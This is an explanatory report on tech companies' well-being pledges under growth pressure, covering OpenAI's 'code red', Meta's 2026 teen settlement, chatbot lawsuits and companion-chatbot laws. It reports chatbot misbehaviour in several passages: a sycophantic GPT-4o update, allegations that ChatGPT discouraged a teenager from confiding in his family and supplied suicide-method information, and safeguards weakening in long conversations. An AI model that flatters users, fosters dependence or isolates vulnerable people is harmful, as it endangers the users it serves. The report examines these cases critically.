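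Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Altman justified lifting the ban on the principle of treating adults like adults, which some employees had also defended in 2020. The principle is reasonable and doesn't depend on growth, but the timing suggests that competition affected how much weight OpenAI gave it.

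### "Code Red" and what followed

At the start of December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red". He told staff to focus on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and postponed other projects, including advertising. The Wall Street Journal reported that his memo also called for "better use of user signals". Such signals include the ratings that had helped make GPT-4o flatter people that April. Under pressure from a rival, OpenAI returned to a source of training data that had already caused it trouble, although ratings can also make a chatbot more useful and the company had promised to test for sycophancy before new releases.

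OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model on December 11, and Altman said he expected the code red to end in January. Ads followed in February, so the code red delayed them only briefly.

The result of the 5% goal isn't public. ChatGPT's weekly audience has grown since then, but weekly figures don't show how many people used it each day.

OpenAI planned to allow adult content in ChatGPT in December 2025, postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026 and shelved it indefinitely that March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons, citing the Financial Times. Models that OpenAI trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Advisers warned about unhealthy emotional attachment, and some employees questioned whether the project fitted the company's mission.

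OpenAI also couldn't reliably keep minors out. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that its age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With 100 million underage users a week, that would let in about 12 million. The Next Web puts the error rate at about 10%.

OpenAI's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the plan, so they got the outcome they wanted. But investors also objected, asking why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* describes the decision as part of a turn toward business products and away from "side quests". OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. With these other pressures on OpenAI, the case is weak evidence that advice about well-being can stop a profitable product. It does show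 that investors sometimes push for caution, particularly when a company's most valuable customers are businesses that don't want a scandal.

OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding on an adult-content option. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the option still had no launch date by September 2026.

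Growth pressure hasn't eased since. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025 (The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*). Its annualized revenue for September was almost four times that, at nearly $50 billion, but this was less than it had led investors to expect (KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*). At the end of November it was still about $50 billion, and quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). OpenAI also has to justify an $852 billion valuation before it sells shares to the public (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026)). It therefore has good reason to reconsider every feature that reduces use.

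### When well-being and retention agree

OpenAI's defense is that people will stay with a product that is good for them. Platforms' own experiments support this view more than critics often admit.

In 2022, Facebook's analysts described a test in which some people received only the few notifications that seemed most valuable to them. These people visited Facebook less at first, but their visits recovered over about a year and eventually rose above those of people who still got the usual number of notifications. A one-month test would have led Facebook to reject a change that was better for both the company and its users.

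Other companies found similar delays when they changed how many ads people got:

- The music service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of ads for 21 months. Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov (2018), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, found that extra ads put people off listening about three times as much as a one-month test would have shown.
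- Google found that poor ads taught people to ignore later ones. It cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by half, as Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang explain in *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015).

A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the cooking chatbot starts sending a daily message asking what's for dinner. Visits immediately rise by 2%, but the share of users who quit each month rises from 2% to 2.3%. After $t$ months, the ratio of visits with the message to visits without it is

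$$1.02 \times \left(\frac{0.977}{0.98}\right)^{t}$$

The ratio falls below 1 after about six and a half months, and after a year the company has 1.7% fewer visits than if it had never sent the messages. A team with an end-of-quarter target would still send them, because the loss comes after the quarter ends.

Companies can also gain by ranking content for quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) brought together evidence from people who had worked on ranking systems. It found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, but platforms could raise retention further by adding signs of quality and asking users what they thought of particular posts.

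Cunningham and colleagues also found that ranking changes seldom affect well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. A user may stay longer because the recipes are better, yet be no happier. So these experiments refute the idea that a company always loses users by favoring quality, but they don't show that whatever keeps users is good for them.

The interests of a company and its users align least when people have trouble stopping. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song used an experiment and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A company that helped people with those problems would lose some visits they would rather not make, and they might not stay longer in return.

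Hiding unpleasant content can also reduce engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads. Six weeks may be too short to reveal a later gain, as with Facebook's notifications, but a company would have to accept the initial loss without knowing whether a gain would follow.

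Averages can also hide harm to a few users. If a warmer chatbot pleases 99 users in 100 and makes the other one dependent, average retention will rise, so even a ten-year test of return visits would favor the warmer version.

A chatbot maker could find out which changes take a long time to show benefits by keeping a random group of users on the old design for a year, as Facebook did. That is hard to do with whole models because companies replace them every few months, but it would be much easier with a single feature, such as a break reminder or an offer to continue at the end of an answer. The company would also have to ask people in both groups how they were doing.

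## What lawsuits and settlements changed

Until 2026, Meta could weaken or withdraw most of its safety features for teenagers at any time, because it had promised them only in blog posts and announcements. In August that year, it settled with most US states and agreed to a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge turns into a court order. If Meta breaks that order, it can be back before the judge within weeks, rather than facing only bad publicity.

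### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

Families, school districts and state governments had been suing the platforms for years, and the first of these cases reached juries early in 2026.

| Date | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 24 | New Mexico against Meta, jury verdict | $375 million in penalties |
| March 25 | A 20-year-old woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6 million; the trial judge upheld the verdict in June, and it is under appeal |
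| May | A Kentucky school district against Meta | Settlement shortly before trial |
| Early August | New Mexico against Meta, judge's order | $567 million fund to reduce harm to young people |
| August 26 | 47 states and four other jurisdictions against Meta | About $12 billion guaranteed, up to $17.1 billion, and new duties |
| August 26 | Texas against Meta | More than $1 billion and similar duties |
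| September | Alabama against TikTok | $116.2 million, a further $183.8 million if enough other states settle, and new duties |

A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing platforms that harm young people, in a case brought by a woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The $6 million award was small for the companies. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to PBS, so it takes in $6 million in about 16 minutes.

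But the case was a bellwether, a test trial that lawyers use to estimate what similar claims are worth. If 3,000 other people had comparable claims, 40% of them won, and each winner got $6 million, the company would owe $7.2 billion. Fortune's *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (2026) reported that Meta had settled the school district's case before a June trial. That trial, over the claims of a district with only about 1,600 students, would have given the same kind of estimate for school districts.

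In New Mexico, the jury's penalties and the judge's fund total $942 million, which fits the "nearly $1 billion judgment" that EPIC, a privacy organization, describes. New Mexico also won a $25 billion judgment against Meta, but that case was about data privacy and has little to do with teenagers' well-being.

The states' federal trial began in Oakland on August 18, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to the evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. The trial probably affected the timing, but the terms were not worked out in just those eight days, since the two sides told the court in their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment*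 (2026) that they had been negotiating for more than two years.

Reports of the settlement total differ because Meta includes Texas. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion for 52 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories. Without Texas, the total is up to $17.1 billion for 51. Florida is still suing, and its attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts".

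The guaranteed $12 billion, spread over ten years, is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's test of hiding like counts reduced advertising revenue by 1%, which would be roughly $2 billion a year across the whole company today. Hiding everyone's like counts would therefore have lost Meta more money than avoiding a payment of this size would have saved, so the duties in the settlement matter more for users than the money does.

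### Old promises and new duties

Some of the duties repeat what Meta already did, while others go well beyond it.

| Subject | What Meta did voluntarily | What it must do for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Reminder to leave after 60 minutes, which a teenager can swipe away | Two-hour limit across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift |
| Night | Muted notifications | No access to feeds, Stories or Reels from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it; muted notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
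| School hours | No automatic muting | Muted notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays from August 15 to June 15 |
| Like counts | Optional setting to hide them, since 2021 | Hidden by default |
| Appearance filters | Ban on cosmetic-surgery filters for teenagers | The same ban, extended to extreme makeup |
| Strangers | Private accounts by default on Instagram | The same |
| Reports of harmful content | Reporting tools | Answers to 90% of teenagers' reports within six hours |

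The biggest change is the two-hour daily limit, which teenagers can't dismiss. Meta also has to interrupt them after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their total for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes (Meta, 2026). These prompts resemble the old reminders, and many teenagers will presumably dismiss them in the same way.

Parental supervision used to reach hardly any teenagers because so few families set it up. Under the settlement, the limit stays in place until a parent acts, so low uptake now keeps more teenagers under the limit. This gives teenagers a strong reason to ask their parents to link accounts. It also gives them a reason to get an older friend to pose as a parent, and Meta has no very good way to check the relationship.

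The limit also covers less than its name suggests, because it doesn't count direct messages or any video or audio at least 22 minutes long. These exceptions make sense, since a teenager may need to reach a friend in trouble, and a documentary differs from an hour of short clips. But someone who spends four hours a day on Instagram, two of them in group chats, can continue to do so under the limit.

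Other duties are more precise than anything Meta had promised. An auditor with Meta's records can check whether the company answered 90% of reports within six hours, but an outsider couldn't test a pledge to make reporting easy. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), an injunction will also bar Meta from making false or misleading statements about its safety features. This covers future well-being pledges, so if Meta claims that a new tool protects teenagers when its own tests show otherwise, the states can take the claim to court.

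Most of the duties last ten years, but the daily limit and the night block, the two most likely to reduce usage, have an initial commitment of only five years. They could expire just as a child who is now eight turns 13.

Calling the earlier steps voluntary is also a little generous. The states sued in October 2023 and were in settlement talks with Meta by the summer of 2024. Meta launched Teen Accounts in September 2024. Instagram launched Take a Break in December 2021, the day before Mosseri testified to a Senate committee and a few weeks after a group of states announced an investigation. Meta may have wanted to make these changes anyway, but it chose to launch them when it needed to show that it was acting.

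### Age checks

A limit for teenagers works only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. The settlement therefore requires Meta, within a year, to sort its users in the participating states into adults, teenagers and children under 13, and sets maximum error rates for this.

The rates cover minors whom a check mistakes for adults. For checks that Meta licenses from other companies, the maximum rate after one year is 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds. For Meta's own methods, it is 7% and 14% after one year and 5% and 10% after two. If Instagram had 100,000 users in each age group in a state, Meta's own method could treat 5,000 of the younger group and 10,000 of the older group as adults after two years and still meet the standard. The rates leave out teenagers who get around the check, such as by using a sibling's face, so the number treated as adults may be higher.

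Meta can still fail this standard. OpenAI's age check for adult content, which has a reported error rate of about 12%, would meet Meta's first-year standard for 16- and 17-year-olds but not the one for younger teenagers.

The settlement sets no maximum for the opposite mistake, treating an adult as a teenager, but adults can appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that everyone will have to give up some anonymity so that Meta can find the minors (EFF, 2026). It also points out that Meta will have to watch its users more closely, for example to spot adults who behave like teenagers and to match second accounts by phone number or device. The settlement requires data from the age checks to be deleted within a "reasonable" time after use, but doesn't define "reasonable".

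EFF is right about the drawback, and no time limit for teenagers avoids it entirely. But Meta already estimated ages and tracked behavior to sell advertising. The settlement adds a new use for such tracking and makes some of it compulsory for ten years.

### The auditor and the research foundation

An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance every year for five years. The auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and systems, and interview staff, although Meta may withhold legally privileged material. Outside testers who tried Instagram's safety tools in 2025 could only open accounts and see what happened.

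The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general from both parties. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations don't bind the company. Meta also has a say in who gets the job, because both sides must approve the auditor.

The public will see much less. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organization of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that summaries will be public. A summary might show that Meta met the six-hour target but omit how many teenagers received unwanted sexual messages. Parents would know that Meta had kept its promise but still couldn't judge how safe Instagram is.

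Béjar, who testified at the trial, made a related objection. He wants "effectiveness obligations" that would require Meta to reduce the harm young people report, as measured by someone other than Meta. The Colorado Attorney General's Office says the auditor and the states will assess whether the features are effective as well as whether they exist. That helps somewhat, but Meta will have mostly done what it agreed to do if it installs every feature on time, even if teenagers report as many bad experiences as before.

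The settlement also sets up an independent foundation for research on social media and teenagers' well-being, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. Researchers could use the data to study the daily limit, for instance by comparing teenagers' sleep before and after it starts. However, the families who agree may not be typical, and the most revealing evidence about Meta came from its own A/B tests. Meta does not commit to sharing those tests in its description of the foundation.

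### The second phase

Meta argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app will move to another, and the settlement includes a way to deal with that. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent duties, a second phase begins:

- The daily limit falls from two hours to one.
- The night block grows from midnight–6 a.m. to 10 p.m.–7 a.m.
- Both duties last ten years instead of five.
- Meta pays the states roughly another $5 billion.

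The rivals can accept the duties in a settlement or adopt them voluntarily with verification, or a state or federal law can impose them. The rivals must also take on comparable payments. Meta's announcement mentions only YouTube and TikTok, but Bansal and Hendrix found that the settlement also mentions Snap.

The tighter limit may reduce use less than it seems to, because Meta describes it as one hour "per app", while the present two hours cover Instagram and Facebook together. A girl who uses only Instagram would lose an hour, but one who spends an hour on each app might lose nothing.

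This arrangement gives each state a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the extra payment a bounty and found no precedent for it. A state should sue TikTok because TikTok has broken the law, and it is awkward if Meta also pays the state for doing so. But the second phase addresses the main reason companies give for not limiting use on their own, without waiting for Congress.

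Google and TikTok face a difficult choice. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a research organization that generally favors free markets, told Bansal and Hendrix that the companies can avoid future suits by the states if they accept the design changes and pay about $5.3 billion. An expert quoted by Scientific American thought they had every incentive to join.

TikTok's settlement with Alabama suggests that it will seek less demanding terms first. Keller found that some of the wording is identical to Meta's but the commitments are weaker. Alabama also has a financial incentive to encourage other states to settle with TikTok, because its payment more than doubles if enough of them do. If many states accept, TikTok could establish a lower standard than the one Meta is urging it to adopt.

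Meta's duties under the settlement could also weaken if a rival gets more favorable terms for comparable claims, because Meta can then get the same terms. Conversely, if Meta accepts stricter terms from one participating state, all the others get the benefit of them. The condition for the second phase may no longer hold if a new, similar app gains at least 5 million teenage users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. The app has to resemble the existing platforms, so teenagers' use of a chatbot probably wouldn't count.

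### What Meta kept

The settlement does not restrict infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix, and teenagers will still see a personalized feed when they open Instagram. Within four months, Meta must give them the option of a chronological feed of posts from friends and accounts they follow, no more than three taps away. They can also turn off autoplay. YouTube went further in 2021, when it turned autoplay off by default for teenagers without a settlement requiring it to.

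Few teenagers will choose the plain feed, judging by the uptake figures that Chapman and Steinberg of the Knight-Georgetown Institute collected for other optional features. Meta must remind teenagers of the option periodically, which should raise the number somewhat. Parents can also require the plain feed, but only if they use supervision, and few do.

Meta had a commercial reason to resist a different default feed. In a large experiment around the 2020 election, academics working with the company moved some adults to a chronological feed, and those people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. A different default would have affected nearly all teenagers from the first minute of use, whereas a two-hour limit stops a small share of them late in the day.

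None of the announced duties changes the metric that product teams are expected to raise. A team at Instagram can still get a feature approved because it increases daily use among 15-year-olds, provided those teenagers stay under two hours a day and off the app after midnight.

### Speech, parents and the states

Courts might have blocked a law that imposed the same limits, as one did when Virginia passed a one-hour daily limit. They have often found that such laws restrict more speech than the First Amendment to the US Constitution allows. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the settlement doesn't face the same objections because Meta agreed to it.

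The problem, as Keller sees it, is that state officials can get a company to agree to things the Constitution would stop them from ordering, and the teenagers affected have no chance to object. A judge must find a consent judgment fair, reasonable and consistent with the law and public policy, but when both sides ask for approval, nobody in the courtroom has the job of arguing against it.

Meta has to keep certain kinds of content away from teenagers. EFF points out that the company has used one of these categories, restricted goods and services, to remove information about abortion medication. The content rules aren't new, but a state attorney general can now threaten to enforce them. A company that isn't sure whether a post about contraception is allowed may hide it to be safe. This danger is still a prediction, and how serious it becomes will depend on whether the states use that power.

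Other critics think the deal requires too little of Meta. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which also represents families suing chatbot makers, said the deal relied too much on parents and should have dealt with the algorithms that keep children on the apps. EPIC wanted the deal to do more about Meta's use of data. Fortune (2026) reported that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, also considers the deal weak.

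EFF and Jain could both have supported a plain feed by default that teenagers could change themselves, although EFF objects to restrictions on teenagers and Jain wants more done to protect them. That default wouldn't shut anyone out or depend on a parent.

The settlement's defenders have a good case too. The Colorado Attorney General's Office says the changes go further than any court had ever ordered. The states got them without years of appeals and without risking a loss at trial, after which Meta would have owed them nothing. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, said young people had been asking for years for hidden like counts and less intrusive notifications.

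The settlement leaves in place the claims of individuals and school districts against Meta, so the company can expect more trials, where its internal studies will again be evidence.

### Chatbot makers in court

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, exactly a year before Meta's settlement. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about methods, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages but no one intervened.

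That October, they also alleged that in the year before Adam's death, OpenAI had relaxed its rules so that ChatGPT would stay in conversations about suicide that it had previously been told to refuse. The allegation bears directly on growth pressure, but even if true, it doesn't prove a commercial motive, since breaking off a conversation can be cruel to someone in despair. OpenAI's internal messages about the change would be better evidence of its motive.

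OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more suits followed in November 2025, some over deaths and others over delusions and breakdowns.

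Character.AI has been in court longer. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became deeply attached to one of its characters and later killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling mattered for other families because the company had hoped to end the case on that ground.

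In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They didn't publish the terms. A private settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't put an auditor in place, and it ends the court process that makes internal documents public. State governments are more likely to insist on public duties. Kentucky, one of the four states in the Oakland trial against Meta, sued Character.AI the same month.

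These cases haven't produced anything like the record about Meta. Most of what is known about OpenAI's internal decisions comes from its own posts and from employees who talked to reporters.

### Inquiries and statutes

On September 11, 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. The commission asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they test for harm to children and what they do about it.

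The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. The companies' answers could fill many gaps in what outsiders know, such as whether anyone at OpenAI has the authority to stop a launch over emotional dependence. But the commission doesn't have to publish the answers, and the inquiry requires the companies to report on their safeguards but not to add any.

California went further a month later. Its law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and contains several duties:

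- A chatbot that people might mistake for a human must be identified as an AI.
- The operator must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services, and must publish it.
- If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human.
- The operator must take reasonable measures to keep it from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

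People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or for $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The law requires a reminder after three hours, which is a long time for a measure meant to protect children. Instagram has to shut teenagers out after two. ChatGPT might still have trouble complying, because its reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat. The law refers to continuing interactions, and a court might have to decide whether several chats in a row count as one interaction.

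From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that the chatbot got better at recognizing people in danger, or that more people in danger used it. It would be more useful to know how often the chatbot made a referral when one was needed, though someone would first have to decide which conversations needed one.

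An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to keep chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbots more, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots unless companies could show that the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said it might amount to a ban. In both the Meta settlement and the California law, negotiators found it easier to agree on warnings, age checks and time limits than on changes to the design that keeps people using the product.

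New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind all users regularly, including adults, that the companion isn't human. Washington State's law, passed in 2026 and effective in January 2027, comes closest to what California dropped. It requires companies to prevent chatbots from using manipulative techniques to prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, such as urging them to return for companionship. Lawyers will argue about which messages are manipulative and which are just friendly. But if the law works as written, a team could no longer defend urging a minor to return just by showing that it increases return visits.

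### Which safeguards came first

King told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't have the five to seven years that social media companies took to work out how to treat children. Facebook made its pledge in December 2017 and accepted court-enforced duties almost nine years later. OpenAI made its comparable pledge on August 4, 2025, and California enacted a law on companion chatbots ten weeks later.

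The order of events gives some idea of which safeguards companies adopted on their own.

| Safeguard | Date | Legal pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits only adults to Claude | 2023 | Before any of these suits |
| Character.AI gives teenagers a separate model and reminds users after an hour | December 2024 | Two months after Garcia's suit and within days of another |
| OpenAI withdraws the sycophantic GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Before the Raine suit |
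| ChatGPT shows break reminders | August 4, 2025 | Three weeks before the Raine suit |
| ChatGPT gets parental controls | September 2025 | A month after the Raine suit and weeks after the federal inquiry began |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | After several suits, the federal inquiry and the signing of SB 243 |
| Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters | January 2026 | Shortly before the New Mexico trial |
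| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | A year after the Raine suit, with several others pending |

Most safeguards for teenagers came after a lawsuit or an inquiry had begun. The clearest case is Character.AI, which had offered milder protections for almost a year but ended open-ended chat for minors only when it faced lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a new law at once. The change noticeably reduced usage.

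Timing alone can't show why a company acted. OpenAI released parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, which is quick for a feature of that size, so the company may already have been working on them. The suit would then have affected when it released them more than whether it did. A company may also be responding to the newspaper stories and worried parents that tend to accompany lawsuits. OpenAI's August pledge followed months of reports about people who had lost touch with reality while using ChatGPT.

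Changes to how a model talks mostly came before the related lawsuits. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update because users ridiculed it, and it made the less validating GPT-5 the default nearly three weeks before the Raine suit. GPT-5 is the best evidence that a chatbot maker will accept some loss of popularity without being sued over the harm, although OpenAI soon reversed part of the change.

Adults have gained less from this legal pressure. Meta's time limits and California's requirement for break reminders apply only to users under 18. ChatGPT shows break reminders to adults too, but California law wouldn't stop OpenAI from removing them for adults if it found that they reduced return visits.

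## How far the comparison with chatbots carries

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would keep showing adults break reminders if they reduced return visits. The closest evidence is what Meta, YouTube and TikTok did in similar situations. But they run a different kind of product, and outsiders have seen only part of their record.

### Who writes the words

Most of what people see on Instagram comes from other people, and Meta decides the order. A chatbot maker trains the model that writes every answer. In *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, Hinduja (2026) argues that the products are so different that child-safety rules for one fit the other badly. For thirty years those rules have centered on who is talking to a child, but a child using a general-purpose assistant isn't talking to another person.

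This control helps a company that means its pledge. After Facebook changed its ranking formula, it had to deal with publishers and political parties that adapted to the change. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update and returned everyone to an earlier version in about a day. But the same control also gives a company under pressure to grow more ways to appeal to users. Facebook couldn't make a user's friends wittier or more admiring, whereas a chatbot maker can train its model to be both.

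Control also brings legal risk. In the United States, Section 230 generally shields social media companies from liability for what users post. Carozza and Nossel (2025) report in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that legal experts largely agree chatbots won't have similar protection. (Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions.) Chatbot makers therefore have more reason than the platforms had to keep promises about answers that could lead to a death and a lawsuit, but little extra reason to keep promises about habits that slowly leave people lonelier. Few users would sue over loneliness, and it would be hard to prove that a chatbot caused it.

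### What outsiders can check

A published model specification gives outsiders specific rules to test. The Youth AI Safety Institute could check OpenAI's rule against romantic roleplay with minors by asking its chatbot for it. Meta's community standards run to roughly 80 pages, but they govern what users may post, and the goals of Meta's feed became public mainly through leaks. Some chatbot makers offer less to test than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Carozza and Nossel counted just over three pages in Meta AI's use policy.

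A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time, so a short test can miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot encourages a girl to keep a secret from her parents in one conversation out of 200. A tester who runs 100 conversations has a 61% chance of never seeing this, because $0.995^{100} \approx 0.61$. If a million girls each had one conversation, about 5,000 would get the bad advice.

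Real chatbot conversations are much harder to study than test ones. Researchers can examine a social media feed from outside by collecting what it shows, at least for public profiles, but only the user and the company see a chat (Belli, 2026, *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*). Outside auditors can study real chats only if users donate them or the company shares them. Social media platforms have withdrawn such access before. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads, and in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics.

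Outsiders can therefore check a promise about how a chatbot answers more easily than they could check Facebook's promise about its feed. But a well-being pledge is ultimately a promise about what months of use do to people, which is harder to check.

### Work, memory and warmth

People use chatbots for many practical tasks. Hinduja cites a Pew survey in which American teenagers most often used them for schoolwork and finding information. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites Pew figures showing that about half of adults use chatbots and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. Someone who wants a contract summarized gains nothing from a longer chat, and businesses watch what they spend. For this kind of use, the pressure to grow mostly pushes a company to give better answers, and that is a good reason to expect chatbot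 makers to do better than the social media platforms.

But one person often uses the same chatbot for both purposes. Adam Raine reportedly began with homework and came to confide in ChatGPT over the following months. Hinduja thinks the danger came from long, emotionally attuned conversations with a system that had a memory, and from safeguards that worked early in a session but failed later. In a national survey by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, 60% of teenage users turned to conversational AI for friendship and 49% for emotional support. These figures are much higher than Pew's for adults, perhaps because the surveys used different questions and sampled different age groups.

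For companionship, the social media record may be too optimistic a guide, because a feed has no close equivalent to a chatbot's memory and warmth. TikTok tracks which videos a girl watches to the end, but a chatbot can also follow up on her chemistry exam. If she leaves that chatbot, she loses something a rival can't immediately replace, so attachment can raise retention even when the answers get no better. Warmth may even make the answers worse. A July 2025 paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, cited by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that training models to be warmer made them less reliable.

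A new model also changes the chatbot for everyone who uses it, often within days. Platforms change their ranking for everyone too, but each feed still depends on what a user's friends and favorite accounts post. A single training decision for a chatbot can do harm very quickly, as in April 2025, or do good just as fast. Outsiders can put the same questions to both versions and see what changed, if the company announces its updates and keeps the old version available.

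### The platform record as a sample

The record covers three companies, and most of the detailed evidence comes from one of them, Meta. Zuckerberg was involved in at least three of Meta's four known decisions about whether to launch safer designs that lowered usage, so those decisions are closer to repeated judgments by one executive than to four separate tests of how companies behave.

Outsiders also see a skewed selection of what happened. Employees leak documents that trouble them but have little reason to leak records of meetings that went well, and plaintiffs quote the documents that help their case.

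Suppose a company's well-being pledge conflicts with usage 20 times, and the company keeps the pledge 12 times and breaks it 8 times. If each breach has a 50% chance of becoming public and each kept pledge has a 5% chance, outsiders will learn on average of 4 breaches and 0.6 kept pledges. Breaches will then make up about 87% of the known cases, although they are 40% of all cases.

The company can correct some of this selection bias, since it has good reason to publicize the promises it kept. If it revealed a quarter of them, outsiders would see three kept promises and four broken ones, and the share of broken ones would fall to 57%. Meta has tried this by pointing to private accounts for teenagers. It could also have presented more such cases in court, with the usage figures attached. It may have publicized only a few because few exist, or because its lawyers dislike publishing internal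 tests of any kind. Selection can also hide bad news, because a company may withhold privileged documents or never run a study that could embarrass it.

JCOTS concludes from the social media years that companies' voluntary commitments "have been largely ineffective at addressing harms". It also notes that hard data came out through whistleblowers, journalism and lawsuits, so its conclusion rests partly on a skewed sample. The record is good evidence of how a pledge fails, for example when executives won't accept a fix that lowers the metric it is meant to correct, but not of how often pledges fail.

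Social media companies' record on well-being pledges applies most directly to the chatbots those companies make themselves. Meta, Google and TikTok all have chatbots, and Zuckerberg still runs Meta. The record is a weaker guide to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have different leaders and sources of revenue.

### How much harm social media does to teenagers

Researchers also disagree about how much the platforms' promises mattered to teenagers' health. In a leading study on the skeptical side, *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski of the University of Oxford used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain. Such surveys let researchers choose among many questions and statistical adjustments, so Orben and Przybylski ran the analysis in thousands of defensible ways. Digital technology use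 explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and its association with well-being was only slightly more negative than that of regularly eating potatoes.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied in *Specification Curve Analysis Shows That Social Media Use Is Linked to Poor Mental Health, Especially Among Girls* (2022). They reanalyzed data the Oxford study had used, but separated social media from television and other screens, and girls from boys. For girls, they found links of roughly 0.1 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. A simple correlation of 0.2 corresponds to about 4% of the variation, ten times the Oxford figure.

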